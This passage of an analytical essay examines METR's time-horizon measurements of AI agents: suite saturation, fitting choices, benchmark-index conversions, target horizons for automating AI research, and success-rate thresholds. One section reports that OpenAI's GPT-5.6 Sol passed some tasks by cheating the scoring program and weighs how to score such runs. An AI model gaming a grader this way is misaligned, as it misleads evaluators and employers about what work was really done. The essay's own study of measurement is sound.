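Nguyen and Fithian point out that the models' release dates play no part in estimating their horizons, so the exponential growth is something METR found in the data, and they do not dispute it. They also find that the doublings between two and 30 minutes are unusually easy, yet the harder doublings above half an hour have so far come faster. Models took about two years to get from 3.5 minutes to an hour, a range that includes most of the easy doublings, and then less than a year to get from one hour to 12. If Nguyen and Fithian are right about the easy doublings, ability has accelerated more than the growth in horizons indicates. The main reason to be cautious about that conclusion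 is that the lengths of the long tasks are guesses.

### The ceiling

By the end of February 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed, and its *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". On an ordinary benchmark near saturation, every strong model scores close to the maximum, but time horizon estimates have no maximum, so they become unstable instead.

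As a simplified example, suppose a suite's ten longest tasks each take 16 hours, and results on shorter tasks have already fixed the slope of an agent's curve at β = 1. METR's formula for the agent's time horizon then reduces to h = t × p/(1 − p), where t is 16 hours and p is the share of the ten tasks that the agent completes.

- Five out of ten gives a horizon of 16 hours, and six gives 24.
- Eight gives 64 hours, and nine gives 144.
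- With ten there is no answer, because a longer horizon always makes ten successes more probable.

At the lower end one extra success adds eight hours to the horizon. Near the top it adds 80. Real suites have tasks of many lengths, which softens the effect, but Claude Opus 4.6 was strong enough to show it clearly. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved this model's horizon from 14 and a half hours to something like eight or 20. (He was probably recalling the figure from before the March correction. A cut of 17% turns it into 12.)

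The resulting uncertainty is lopsided because few failures remain to set an upper limit. For Claude Opus 4.6, the lower limit is a little under half the estimate, while the upper limit is five and a half times the estimate. The seven-month prediction can fail even on such noisy data because its failure depends on the lower limits. Choosing between doubling times of three and four months depends on the upper limits. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a three-month doubling time gives about 14 hours for February 2026, which is as compatible with the measurement as the seven hours given by a four-month doubling time.

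Adding more long tasks narrows the interval, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 when METR enlarged the suite. A better fitting method can also help a little. METR estimates the slope β separately for each agent, but an agent that rarely fails provides little evidence of how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian tested a version with a single slope for all agents, which a METR researcher had tried earlier. It predicted held-out results better than METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the many failures of weaker models help estimate a strong model's curve, but the task length at which the strong model starts to fail remains unknown until someone tests it on long enough tasks.

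On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The model's estimate is therefore best read as the limit of what TH1.1 can reliably measure. TH1.1 could not have reliably detected a true horizon of 30 hours, for example. It also cannot settle Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year.

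The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. Marcus thought this a distraction, because the suite still has plenty of room to measure horizons at 80% success instead of 50%. Naam's reading of METR's chart supports his point about the suite, putting the 80% horizon of Mythos at about four hours, well inside the range of the tasks. But the 80% horizon is also an unsteady measure. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Going from 27 minutes to four hours in under five months would be a doubling every six weeks, far faster than any rate METR has reported. Some of that jump probably reflects the new suite and noise.

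### When the result depends on how cheating is scored

When a model's time horizon is close to the longest the task suite can measure, the estimate can depend as much on how evaluators score a few disputed runs as on the model's ability. METR gave three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring the runs in which the model cheated.

Suppose an agent completes five of the ten 16-hour tasks from the simplified case honestly, fails two, and passes the other three by cheating the scoring program. Its success rate is 80% if the three cheated tasks count as successes and 50% if they count as failures.

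- If cheating counts as failure, the agent has five successes in ten and a horizon of 16 hours.
- If the three runs are left out, it has five in seven and a horizon of 40 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it has eight in ten and a horizon of 64 hours.

Counting runs in which the agent cheated as failures measures how often it delivers the work it was asked for, which is what an employer would want to know. Leaving them out assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes is hard to justify as a measure of useful work, but it puts an upper limit on what the agent might have done honestly.

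The gap between 16 and 64 hours is two doublings, which shifts a forecast by eight months if the doubling time is four months. Cheating would matter less on a suite with many harder tasks, because the horizon would then depend on hundreds of runs and no single disputed run could change it much. Cheating could also make the measured horizon grow faster than the true one, if newer models cheat more often and METR's reviewers miss a constant share of the cases.

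### The longer tasks of November 2026

Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they are expensive to time. Lee calculated that one timed human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs for weeks to take part. He thought tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours could keep the measure useful for at least a couple more years, but doubted that METR would find enough people to attempt them.

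On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment and colleagues on public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development. It includes new tasks, called TH2, which according to Newsroom America are estimated to take humans far longer than the tasks in the original suite and are in some cases more open-ended. METR found that progress remained exponential on tasks that a program can check, but models did much worse on the judgment tasks.

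Continued exponential progress on much harder tasks is important evidence against the view that the rapid growth in the spring results came from models exhausting a task suite that was too easy for them. It is weaker evidence about the exact growth rate, because errors in the estimated task lengths can distort the trend, and longer tasks leave more room for such errors.

A change of suite can also lead forecasters to miscalculate the doubling time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days apart. On TH1.1 their horizons were 214 and 320 minutes, which implies a doubling every 188 days. But GPT-5's horizon on the old suite was 138 minutes. A forecaster who recorded that figure in August and later compared it with the TH1.1 figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would have found a doubling every 90 days, with about half of the apparent growth rate due to the change of tasks.

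Anyone who compares a TH2 horizon with the 12 or 16 hours of early 2026 risks the same error. Estimating a growth rate for the whole period requires running older models on the new tasks too, which gets harder with time. When METR moved to TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Testing the oldest models on very long tasks would also be of little use, because they would fail all of them, and a horizon can't be estimated well from only failures or only successes. Connecting the two scales therefore requires models whose horizons fall well within the range of both suites.

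### Horizons inferred for models that METR has not measured

METR does not measure every leading model. In August 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon estimate. METR attributes the gaps to limited capacity (an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks) and warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. It prioritizes evaluations that companies or others use to assess the risks of autonomous AI.

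Forecasters fill these gaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Like METR's method, it uses statistics to estimate the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the test together. According to Nguyen and Fithian, because the ECI's scale is not tied to human hours or anything else outside the tests, it can combine different benchmarks, but a score means little by itself.

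Naam reports that, among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five ECI points. A forecaster can therefore estimate a new model's horizon by starting from a model whose 80% horizon is known and doubling that horizon for every five points by which the new model scores higher. If the known model has an 80% horizon of four hours, the estimate is eight hours for a model that scores five points higher and 16 hours for one that scores ten points higher. By the same rule, a gain of 15 ECI points in a year would imply three doublings of the horizon, or one every four months.

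By Naam's figures, this method gives an 80% horizon of about nine hours for the OpenAI models he used in his comparison with the company's internal work, and about six hours for Google's models. He also cites Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used an index that Anthropic calculates internally to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. If Todd's figure is a 50% horizon, the two men's estimates are fairly close, since 50% horizons have typically been at least four times as long as 80% horizons.

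The conversion from points to time horizon is exponential, so the effect of a small error in the number of points per doubling grows quickly. A 15-point gain multiplies the horizon by eight if each doubling takes five points, by about 13 if it takes four, and by less than six if it takes six. A handful of models is too few to estimate this number that precisely. A model can also gain points on benchmarks that have little to do with long tasks. If it became much better at short mathematics problems, the conversion would give it a longer horizon, whether or not it could manage a two-day software project.

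The conversion is also a poor test of whether the horizon trend has continued. It assumes a fixed relation between index and horizon, so a steady rise in the index always implies steady exponential growth in the horizon. Naam cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Under a fixed conversion, this means that horizons double 1.9 times as often, even if no agent has attempted a long task. The conversion would also fail if models stopped improving on week-long work but kept improving at everything else, because the inferred horizons would keep rising.

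Comparing the index with horizons that METR did measure is more informative. Marcus made this comparison in May to calm alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, which was not far off trend on the ECI according to a graph by Naam. That ECI result is reasonably consistent with the 16-hour horizon, although Marcus presented it as evidence against it. Sixteen hours is far above the 2025 trend, which doubles every seven months, but only moderately above a trend that doubles every four. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Mythos, the 50% horizon doubled about every 138 days, close to the rate METR had already found for models since 2023. The agreement between the index and the measured horizon supports converting ECI scores to horizons for models that score near Mythos. Todd's figure of 30 to 40 hours is longer than any horizon TH1.1 could have confirmed, so the rule he relied on had not been tested at that length.

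## Which horizon would mean that AI research is automated

If Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is right, the strongest models of 2026 are already close to a 40-hour working week, one of the target horizons proposed for automated research. Other forecasters set the target at a month, a year or three years of work. Three work-years are about 6,000 hours, 150 times the 40-hour week, so the choice of target alone can move a forecast by about seven doublings, or more than two years at a doubling time of four months.

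### Targets from a week to three years

The 40-hour figure comes from interviews. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, spoke to 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profits in August and September 2025. Four of them mentioned growing task horizons as a way to track the automation of research, from the one-to-two-hour software tasks of the time to research projects of 40 hours or more. One of the company researchers said that if METR's trend held, you could predict when the 40-hour horizon would arrive, perhaps five doublings later. Forty hours looks more like a round number than a calculated one. But the same researcher thought that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D", and a working week is a reasonable threshold for someone who believes that.

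Kwa and colleagues give a similar horizon for partial automation. In an appendix to METR's 2025 paper, they say AI will likely automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours. Their own forecast targets a much longer horizon of one month, which they chose to estimate when AI could produce large economic value, or take catastrophic actions, without human help.

They compared the month with the time new employees need to become useful because an agent that can work productively for a month could spend the first weeks learning how a company does things and then take on work that requires that knowledge. According to their source, though, new employees need anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year, so a month is near the short end.

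The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires a much longer horizon, but for a narrower achievement, which it calls the automated coder. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes this as the full automation of coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) proposes a more practical test, which is whether an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could pass that test while its engineers still did some things no agent could, and the test does not cover choosing research questions. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had required a three-year horizon for the automated coder, and in 2026 he cut this to one year.

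So the longest target horizon is for the least ambitious kind of automation. The forecasters disagree more about how much ability a given measured horizon indicates than about how hard research is.

### Ngo's scale of human time

The practice of rating AI by human working time owes a lot to Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). It argues against treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, as something that either exists or does not. Ngo defines a t-AGI as an AI that outperforms most experts at most intellectual tasks when the experts, but not the AI, are limited to time t per task.

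For Ngo, a one-second AGI would have to recognise objects and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and write short articles, and a one-day AGI would have to run scientific experiments and review papers. A one-month AGI would have to found a startup, become proficient in a new field, write an operating system and make new scientific discoveries. For a one-year AGI, he writes "basically everything". He expected time to matter because even people find it hard to stay coherent over long periods, and because training a model on long tasks takes more computing power and more time, which leaves less data to learn from.

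METR borrowed the month from this list, but its horizon differs from Ngo's in two ways. Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks, whereas Kwa and colleagues say their forecast is for a one-month horizon on software tasks, not a one-month AGI. That makes METR's month easier to reach. But Ngo compares an AI with people who have a month, and people with a month often fail at month-long tasks. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon for their own human testers, whom they paid for up to eight hours a task, it was about an hour and a half. They consider this artificially low because the pay encouraged people to give up early on tasks that were going badly. Still, an AI could plausibly match people who have a month before it reached a one-month horizon by METR's method.

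Ngo's list also supports the work-month as a target for automated research less strongly than its use in forecasts suggests. By his account, a one-month AGI makes discoveries, but he assigns nearly everything else to the one-year AGI.

### Whether long projects divide into short ones

The main argument that a one-month horizon is enough is that larger projects divide into smaller ones. Ngo made this argument for a one-year horizon. Some projects take people far longer, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but he thinks people can almost always break them into parts that don't require the full picture. Anyone who considers a month sufficient has to claim that year-long projects can be divided too. If a year of research consists of twelve month-long studies, an agent that can do each study can do the whole year's research. Large organisations already divide work this way, and no single engineer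 understands the whole of an operating system.

It is unclear how far research projects can be divided into shorter tasks. If a year-long project can be divided into month-long tasks, those might be divided into day-long tasks, and a horizon of one working day would then be enough to automate AI research. But METR measured a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, and humans were still doing most AI research months later.

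Suppose a researcher spends a month testing whether removing near-duplicate documents from a language model's training data improves the model. She takes two days to read and plan, four to build the filter, three to write and test the training script, five to train models of five sizes with and without the filter, three to analyse the results and three to write them up. Her manager could split this project into 20 tasks of one day each.

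Many of the twenty tasks would suit an agent well. For example, "Write a program that removes documents sharing more than 80% of their text with an earlier one, and test it on this sample" has a clear goal and is easy to check. Reliability would still matter, because if each task succeeded 95% of the time and nobody caught the failures, the whole set would succeed only about one time in three. But the list leaves out several things the researcher did during her month.

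The researcher chose the question before she wrote the twenty task descriptions, which already reflect her decisions that duplicates were worth a month of study and that five model sizes would be enough. Giving an agent the planning as the first day's task only partly helps, because a plan can look finished that evening whether or not the study is worth doing, and it takes weeks to find out. In mathematics, too, finding the right way to divide a problem is often the hard part.

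In 15 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two said the difficulty is telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already produce ideas in bulk. A PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, but models tend to learn what is typical.

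The researcher also remembers her earlier work on the project. Suppose that on day eleven, the model trained on filtered data is bad at programming. She recalls that on day four her filter removed many code files because they all began with the same long licence notice, and she finds the cause in minutes. An agent given day eleven as a separate task sees a bad score and may spend the day adjusting the training settings. Notes would help, and an agent can read a month of logs much faster than a person can, so twenty agents who each did one day would lose less information in the handovers than twenty people who had never worked together. But on day four nobody knew that the licence notices would matter, so the fact may be in the logs but not marked as important.

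If the three smallest models show no benefit by day twelve, a good researcher running the whole project might cancel the two largest runs and spend the rest of the month on something more promising. None of the twenty tasks includes that decision, so agents could complete every remaining task correctly and deliver a flawless report on a study that should have ended a week earlier. The manager can add a review halfway through, but a review that takes the researcher an hour takes a newcomer days, because the newcomer has to work through the first half of the project before judging it.

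METR counts a job as long only if its parts depend on one another, so a study that can be split into twenty independent days of work counts as a one-day task. The claim that a one-month horizon is enough therefore implies that little research requires more than a month of interdependent work. That seems plausible for building a training pipeline, but much less so for a research programme in which each study's question comes from the failures of the last. I know of no measurement that shows whether it is true.

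### How much context the benchmark leaves out

One argument for setting the target far beyond a month is that METR's tasks need little background knowledge. A horizon of 167 hours therefore means a month of work by someone new to the project, and an employee with years on the project gets much more done in that time.

The best evidence is the small experiment on METR's own software that gave the 5-to-18-fold gap. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from an internal codebase, split one of them in two, and recorded how long the code's maintainers took to fix each one. Outside contractors attempted four of the six repairs, and three models from 2024 attempted all of them. The maintainers graded the work as they would a colleague's, on a scale from 0 for a repair that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for one they could accept as it stood. A repair that needed small changes first got 0.25.

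| Repair | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade | Best model's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash while saving a plot | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Correction to a statistical method | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The clearest example is the comments, which took a maintainer five minutes but which the models failed at in about 30 attempts. The contractor needed an hour and a half. On METR's other tasks, models of that generation usually managed five-minute jobs but often failed at jobs as long as the contractor's. Across the repairs, contractors' times predicted the models' success reasonably well, but maintainers' times did not. Kwa and colleagues concluded that horizons correspond better to the labour of people with little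 context.

Taken at face value, the gap means that one month of an employee's work corresponds to a measured horizon of 5 to 18 months, or roughly 800 to 3,000 hours. Kokotajlo's figure of one year falls inside that range.

But the table also supports a much smaller correction. The contractors needed 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes more than the maintainers, and the extra time was not much longer for the 20-minute repair than for the five-minute ones. That looks more like a fixed delay from getting to know the code than a general slowness. A fixed delay multiplies the time for a five-minute job many times over, but increases the time for a month's work by a much smaller factor. If a newcomer needed three weeks to get into a research project, work that takes an employee a month would take the newcomer less than two months, so the correction would be less than one doubling.

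Getting started surely takes longer on larger projects, and some of what a senior researcher knows takes years to learn. One repair took a maintainer almost four hours and would have been a useful test, but there is no contractor time to compare it with. Four short repairs can show that context matters, but not how much it matters over a month.

The contractors also had to look up unfamiliar tools, whereas the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider codebase. Contractors struggle less with each week on the job. If agents don't improve in the same way, the gap between them will be larger on a month-long project than on these repairs, and measuring tasks by contractor time will overstate what the agents can do.

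A longer target horizon is also harder to forecast, because it lies further from any data. From a horizon of 16 hours, a work-month is a little over three doublings away and three work-years are more than eight, so small assumptions about the later doublings matter a great deal. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that a single parameter of the AI Futures Model, which determines whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Its author would not endorse so much sensitivity to time horizon, and offers a model with 8 parameters instead of 33.

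### A share of the work instead of a threshold

With a single target, research counts as automated once the horizon reaches it and not before. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, replaces the target with a distribution of task lengths and asks what share of research work consists of tasks shorter than the horizon.

The share is measured in working hours, not tasks. For example, if a team does ten one-hour tasks and one 40-hour task, an agent with a one-hour horizon covers ten of the eleven tasks (91%) but only 10 of the 50 hours (20%).

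Tadepalli assumes that above some length h₀ the hours follow a power law, so that the share of hours in tasks longer than T is

S(T) = S(h₀) × (T/h₀)^(−k)

The number k describes how quickly tasks become scarcer as they get longer. S(T) is the share of the work that an agent with horizon T cannot yet do, and doubling the horizon multiplies that share by 2^(−k). Tadepalli's main estimate is k = 1.31, so each doubling cuts the share to about 40% of what it was. If the agent cannot yet do half the work, three successive doublings reduce that share to about 20%, 8% and 3%. The share never reaches zero, so on this view no horizon completes the automation of research, and a forecaster has to choose how much of the work an agent must be able to do for research to count as automated.

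Tadepalli estimated k from the 96 METR tasks whose lengths are based on timed human attempts. Only 15 of them are longer than four hours, where the fitted power law begins, and the longest is 18.5 hours, a ninth of a work-month.

Tadepalli therefore allows a wide range for k, from 0.52 to 1.87. The low value comes from the same METR tasks, with the power law starting at task lengths of one hour instead of four. The high value comes from 246 issues in a METR study of experienced open-source developers. METR had asked those developers for issues that would take at most two hours, which makes long tasks look rarer than they are.

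The table below applies all three values to the same starting point, the 74% of hours in the METR sample that belong to tasks longer than four hours.

| k | Uncovered share left by one doubling | Uncovered at 40 hours | Uncovered at a work-month | Horizon that covers 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 70% | 22% | 11% | almost 8 work-years |
| 1.31 | 40% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 107 hours |
| 1.87 | 27% | 1% | 0.07% | 40 hours |

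A forecaster who wants 99% coverage could defend a target of one week or of eight years, depending on a number that is based on a few dozen tasks. The distribution describes the problem better than a threshold does, but it does not narrow the disagreement over targets.

The coverage levels in the table also conflict with OpenAI's results, though Tadepalli relies only on the rate at which the uncovered share shrinks. With k = 1.31, a 16-hour horizon would cover 88% of the work, yet OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026. Part of the discrepancy comes from assuming that an agent can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, which METR's results contradict. Another part arises because METR's suite is not a sample of research work. The organization wrote or selected tasks that a program could score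 and that METR could afford to pay people to attempt, so hundred-hour tasks are scarce in the suite regardless of how researchers spend their time.

A census of research work would be a much better basis. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its own model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals.

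### Some month-long projects, or nearly all research

"AI can do some month-long projects" is an easier milestone than "AI can do nearly all research work," and much of the confusion over targets comes from treating them as the same. There is a good case that AI reached the first in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks with easily checked results is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of four and now finds even a factor well above 100 plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite, and 20 times that is 240 hours, or almost a month and a half of work. If this one researcher's rough estimate is anywhere near right, agents' horizon on one kind of project passed a month of work while people were still running AI research.

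Some forecasters distinguish reaching a given time horizon from full automation. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader calculates when the trend reaches a one-month horizon and then asks whether the forecaster expects faster progress from there to full automation.

The distance between the milestones matters because the tasks people still have to do can limit the pace of all the research. In Tadepalli's model, research tasks complement one another, so extra work on the automated ones cannot fully make up for missing work on the others. In the strictest version, if people still have to do 10% of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast as it would with people alone, however much computing power the company has. If they have to do 1%, the limit is a hundred times. Going from 90% coverage to 99% therefore raises the limit tenfold, as much as going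 from zero to 90%. Less strict versions of the model allow much higher limits, and Tadepalli notes that no direct estimate exists of how well one kind of research task can replace another.

A longer horizon may not remove that last part, because some of it is short work that would count as easy on METR's scale. Deciding which of three experiments to run can take an experienced researcher an hour, and deciding to cancel the duplicates study might take her even less.

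## The choice of success rate: 50%, 80% or higher

Most of the horizons that forecasters compare with a work-month or a work-year are 50% horizons, but a decision to cancel a study has to be right much more than half the time. Requiring a higher success rate gives the same agent a shorter horizon, so the forecast date for automated research is later.

### Why METR reports 50%

METR's reasons are statistical. In its logistic formula, the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p is

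T(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

When p is one half, the bracket equals 1 and the slope β has no effect. At any other success rate, an error in β changes the horizon, and the proportional error grows as p approaches 1. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. If β is 1, its 80% horizon is four hours and its 99% horizon is just under ten minutes. If β is 0.8, those horizons fall to 2 hours 50 minutes and about three minutes.

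Measuring a 99% horizon well would also take many more tasks, because failures are rare at that level. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of failing at most one task in a sample of 100, which would make it look like a 99% agent. TH1.1 has 228 tasks for the whole range from one second to 30 hours. METR explains that the extra tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on.

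Faulty tasks distort time horizons most at high success rates. Suppose 2% of tasks have a broken scoring program that rejects correct answers. An agent that never makes a mistake on short tasks would score 98% on them, so its 99% horizon would be zero, while its 50% horizon would hardly change. In its March post on modelling choices, METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, so a 99.9% standard would be too strict even for them.

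Errors in the recorded task lengths also distort 80% horizons. If a task recorded as one hour really takes four, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure on a one-hour task. METR roughly estimates that such errors make 80% horizons about 20% too short, though it can't rule out anything from no effect to 50%.

These are good reasons to trust the 50% figure more than the others, but they are unrelated to how reliable an agent must be before a company can hand it a research project.

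### Has the gap between 50% and 80% been stable?

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207. Later models fit this pattern less well.

| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
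| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | TH1.1 | 16 h or more | 3 h 06 min | at least 5.2 |

(The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 follows from the percentage changes in METR's March post. Naam's figure of about four hours for Mythos would make its ratio four.)

Readers noticed the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widening in early 2026. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, one wrote that the 80% series had risen quickly up to o3 and then returned to its earlier, slower growth rate. Another called this a big trend break, since the two series had previously moved together. A third passed on a friend's suggestion that noise had inflated the recent 50% horizons.

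The evidence mostly points to noise. The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March had shortened every model's 80% horizon, including Opus 4.5's 27 minutes. Careless failures on very short tasks lengthen the 50% horizon and shorten the 80% horizon. When METR removed those failures from Opus 4.6's results, the 80% horizon rose to just over two hours and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, a ratio of about four and a half. Errors in the task lengths have the same effects on the strongest models' horizons. After METR tentatively corrected for these errors, the ratio for Opus 4.6 was between five and six on all four curves for which METR could calculate it.

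Fitting a single slope for all agents, which predicts held-out results better than the usual fit, also supports this conclusion. It forces the ratio to be the same for every model, at about 5.2. So the true ratio has probably stayed near five, and the tenfold gaps of late 2025 and early 2026 were largely a product of the usual fit. The Mythos figures are only weak evidence for this, because 16 hours is just the longest horizon that TH1.1 can reliably measure.

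A single 80% horizon is still not very reliable. Opus 4.5's is 27 minutes, which lies in the range from two to 30 minutes where Fithian finds that success rates change little with task length, so a slightly better agent can have a much longer 80% horizon.

### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which the 50% horizon determines all the others. Suppose that an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. If it gets through a four-hour task half the time, it gets through an eight-hour task a quarter of the time, because it has to survive the first four hours and then the next four. For twelve hours the chance is one in eight. The probability of success halves with each further 50% horizon of task length:

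p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

T(p) = h × log₂(1/p)

For 80%, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99%, the factor is 0.0145. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of just over five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

Statisticians say an agent has a constant hazard if, as long as it hasn't yet failed, it is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. This assumption is appealing for long projects, in which one uncaught mistake can ruin everything after it. It implies that every agent's 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon, which is easy to test.

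Every measured ratio in the table is larger than the model's 3.1, and even a true ratio of five would be well above it. The model gives Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, compared with the measured 27 minutes. For Opus 4.6 it gives 3 hours 51 minutes instead of 1 hour 10 minutes, and for Mythos about five hours instead of three.

Agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant hazard implies, and they also seem to succeed at long tasks more often than it implies. On OpenAI's internal research tasks in October 2026, agents succeeded at 46% of those that take people two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 46% should have fallen to about 21%.

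A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce both deviations. Suppose that each task has a constant hazard, but that an agent's 50% horizon is 16 hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes. The ratio is 4.5, even though every task follows Ord's rule, because a growing share of the agent's successes comes from the easy tasks as tasks get longer. The measured ratios are therefore evidence against a constant hazard across METR's suite, but they don't show whether the hazard is constant within a particular project.

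One alternative lets the risk change along the way. The Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, adds a number κ to the formula:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The Weibull curve is the same as Ord's model when κ = 1. When κ is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as an agent gets further into a task, and κ = 0.7 makes the 50% horizon about five times the 80% horizon. Gus Hamilton fitted the Weibull curve to METR's data. METR then compared it with other curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results for that family. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual logistic curve.

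The choice of curve has little effect on the 80% horizon but a large effect on the 99% horizon. The table shows the horizons for an agent whose 50% horizon is 16 hours. The slopes of the logistic and Weibull curves are set so that the 80% horizon is a fifth of that.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 71 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Logistic | 3.2 hours | 31 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
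| Weibull | 3.2 hours | 24 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

The last two curves agree exactly at 50% and 80% but differ by a factor of two at 99%. METR has too few tasks to tell which is more accurate, so a published 99% horizon would depend mostly on the choice of formula.

### What a stricter standard costs in time

If the stricter horizon is r times shorter than the 50% horizon and grows at the same pace, it reaches any given length log₂(r) doublings later. The delay is therefore

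delay = doubling time × log₂(r)

For Mythos, r is 16 divided by 3.1, or about 5.2, which is 2.4 doublings. At a four-month doubling time the delay is 9.5 months, and at seven months it is almost 17. The delay is the same whether the target horizon is a week of work or a year, because the target horizon does not appear in the formula.

Requiring 80% thus delays the forecast date less than many people expect. Replacing a one-month target with a one-year target delays it more, by about 14 months at the same pace. On the three curves in the last table, requiring 99% delays it by 24 to 35 months if the doubling time is four months, and by three and a half to five years if it is seven months.

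All this assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. If the 50% horizon doubled every four months but the 80% horizon every five, starting from 16 hours and 3.1 hours, the 50% horizon would reach a work-month after 13 or 14 months and the 80% horizon after 29. The delay would be 15 months instead of 9.5, and longer still for a more distant target.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been so similar. Marcus replies that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether those curves will keep going. Those data are indeed missing, and the trend could differ at such high success rates because agents occasionally fail at tasks that should be very easy for them. If an agent fails at 2% of tasks whatever their length, its 99% horizon is zero, and it remains zero when the 50% horizon doubles. Developers would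 first have to remove these careless failures, and the growth of the 50% horizon is little help in predicting when they will.

### Marcus's objection and the reply from retries

Marcus's larger complaint is that the 50% threshold is arbitrary and low. He considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI, and says a chart based on 50% success "does not address reliable performance. At all." The delay formula meets this objection only if the horizons at higher success rates grow as fast as the 50% horizon.

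A reader's comment under Marcus's essay offers another reply: the success rate an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its output. If the output goes straight to customers, the reader considers a 50% success rate a disaster and puts the necessary rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%. If a person reviews the output first, the reader argues, 50% can be transformative, because the reviewer can keep the successes and discard the rest.

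The arithmetic behind this is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a reliable check picks out the successes, then n attempts produce at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts are independent, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and a more than 99% chance in seven. A company that can tell which attempts succeeded could therefore already use the agent fairly dependably on tasks at its 50% horizon, and would not need to wait nine or ten months for the 80% horizon to reach the same length.

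Some failures look easy to repair in this way. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found that in half of them the agent had abandoned the task too early. A crude check can detect that an agent stopped before finishing, and a fresh attempt may well get further.

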